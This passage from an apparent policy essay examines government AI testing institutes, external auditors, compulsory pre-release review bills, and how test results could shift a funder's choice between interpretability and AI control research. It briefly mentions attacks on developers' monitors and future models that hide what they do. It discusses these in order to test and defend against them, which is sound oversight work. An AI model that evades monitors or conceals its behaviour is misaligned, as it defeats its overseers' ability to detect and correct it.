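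Even if nobody alters a finding, secrecy makes it less useful. A test result that only the White House reads may help protect federal computers, but a university team won't learn from it that its method fails on the newest models, and a grant-maker won't know to stop funding that method. Security agencies are right to hide the details of an attack that still works, but they could publish which kinds of safeguard failed and how often.

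The British have so far been more open. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day. That same day, Burnham told a committee of MPs that the institute believed, without being certain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). This openness, too, depends on the current government, because a later prime minister could stop the institute from publishing or give it a different job.

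### Auditors, evaluators and compulsory tests

Several changes under way at the end of 2026 could make it easier to learn about developers. The six companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A committee of each company's board will also aim to meet by then to review compliance. The first audit findings are therefore unlikely before 2027. In November, the Associated Press noted that the administration hadn't said how it would check whether companies kept their promises.

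The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have also promoted the work of independent evaluation firms. An evaluator working inside a company could see things that never show up in a finished model, such as a worrying incident during training or an argument between engineers about delaying a launch. But companies can limit what these evaluators see or stop using them, and companies that choose their own evaluators have a reason to pick agreeable ones. A company could reduce the suspicion that it has done so by signing a multi-year contract that lets the evaluator publish without permission.

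Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asks what government testers are for if companies hire outsiders to do the same job. Part of the answer is that someone should check the outside evaluators. A government institute could retest a sample of the models that private firms have approved, and compare firms that work for different developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK institute to move towards this role by helping British testing companies become trusted providers, certified by the national accreditation service.

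A law could go further and make access compulsory. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give certain models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release and to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. In mid-November the bill was still in its early stages, before two House committees. Trump's June order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of models.

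Compulsion would stop developers from withdrawing access, at least from the American government, but testers might learn less. A developer acting under orders may send only the model, without the engineer a willing developer might lend to explain why the model behaves oddly in one kind of test. Because the review has a deadline, a company could also benefit from slowing it down, which would leave testers less time to notice what was missing. Outside researchers might learn even less from the NSA's reviews than they now do from the US centre's, because the NSA is an intelligence agency.

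Audits could give a funder knowledge that model tests can't. A test can show how a model behaves, but not whether its developer plans to double its interpretability team next year. An auditor with a right to see budgets and computing records could check that, as well as the share of the developer's compute that goes to safety. To help a public funder, the law would have to require auditors to report such figures to the government, at least as industry-wide totals. The Accord, as companies have described it, concerns whether systems behave as intended, so it may not produce these figures.

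### What a test result is worth to a funder

Better tests would help the official with £10 million mainly by making success easier to recognise. An institute could try the interpretability team's and the control team's methods on the same unreleased models, containing faults that neither team had planted. It could also judge a bounty for breaking a developer's monitor, because a small laboratory that can't get into the developer's building could send its attack to the institute.

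Tests can also change the official's estimate of whether a research direction will work. The official gave control a 0.2 chance. Suppose a control team has a working prototype, and the institute tests whether it catches most attacks on a new model. The official thinks the prototype would pass with a probability of 0.6 if the direction will eventually work, and 0.2 if it won't. The chance after a pass is then:

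*(0.2 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.43*

After a failure, the estimate falls to 0.11. With the other guesses unchanged, a pass raises the value of control from about 6 pence per pound to nearly 14, and a failure lowers it to under 4. Interpretability was worth about 7 pence, so the result of one test could decide which of the two gets funded.

The 0.6 and 0.2 are also guesses about how well success on today's models predicts success on models that are much better at hiding what they do. If a prototype is as likely to pass when the direction is hopeless as when it is promising, the official learns nothing from the test about which is true. Tests can mislead in other ways too. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that a tester who only checks whether an AI agent booked the right flight could miss a huge mistake it made along the way.

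An institute can only test methods that already exist. If it found that every available monitor missed the same attack, the official would know that the problem was urgent and that developers hadn't solved it, but not whether interpretability, control or some idea from another field would solve it. Hayek's later argument, that some knowledge appears only when people try things, applies to a state laboratory as much as to a ministry that gives grants. The institute's staff can try some ideas themselves, but they work for one employer and will tend to share its views about what is promising.

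Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn the UK institute against becoming a research funder, because this could overstretch its technical staff. The institute already funds research through the Alignment Project, but the concern is reasonable when experienced people are scarce. Its testers could still help without choosing who gets funded. They could publish a list of failures that nobody knows how to fix and test whatever applicants build in response. An official who relied on them for more than that would tend to favour methods with a prototype over better ideas that nobody has built yet.
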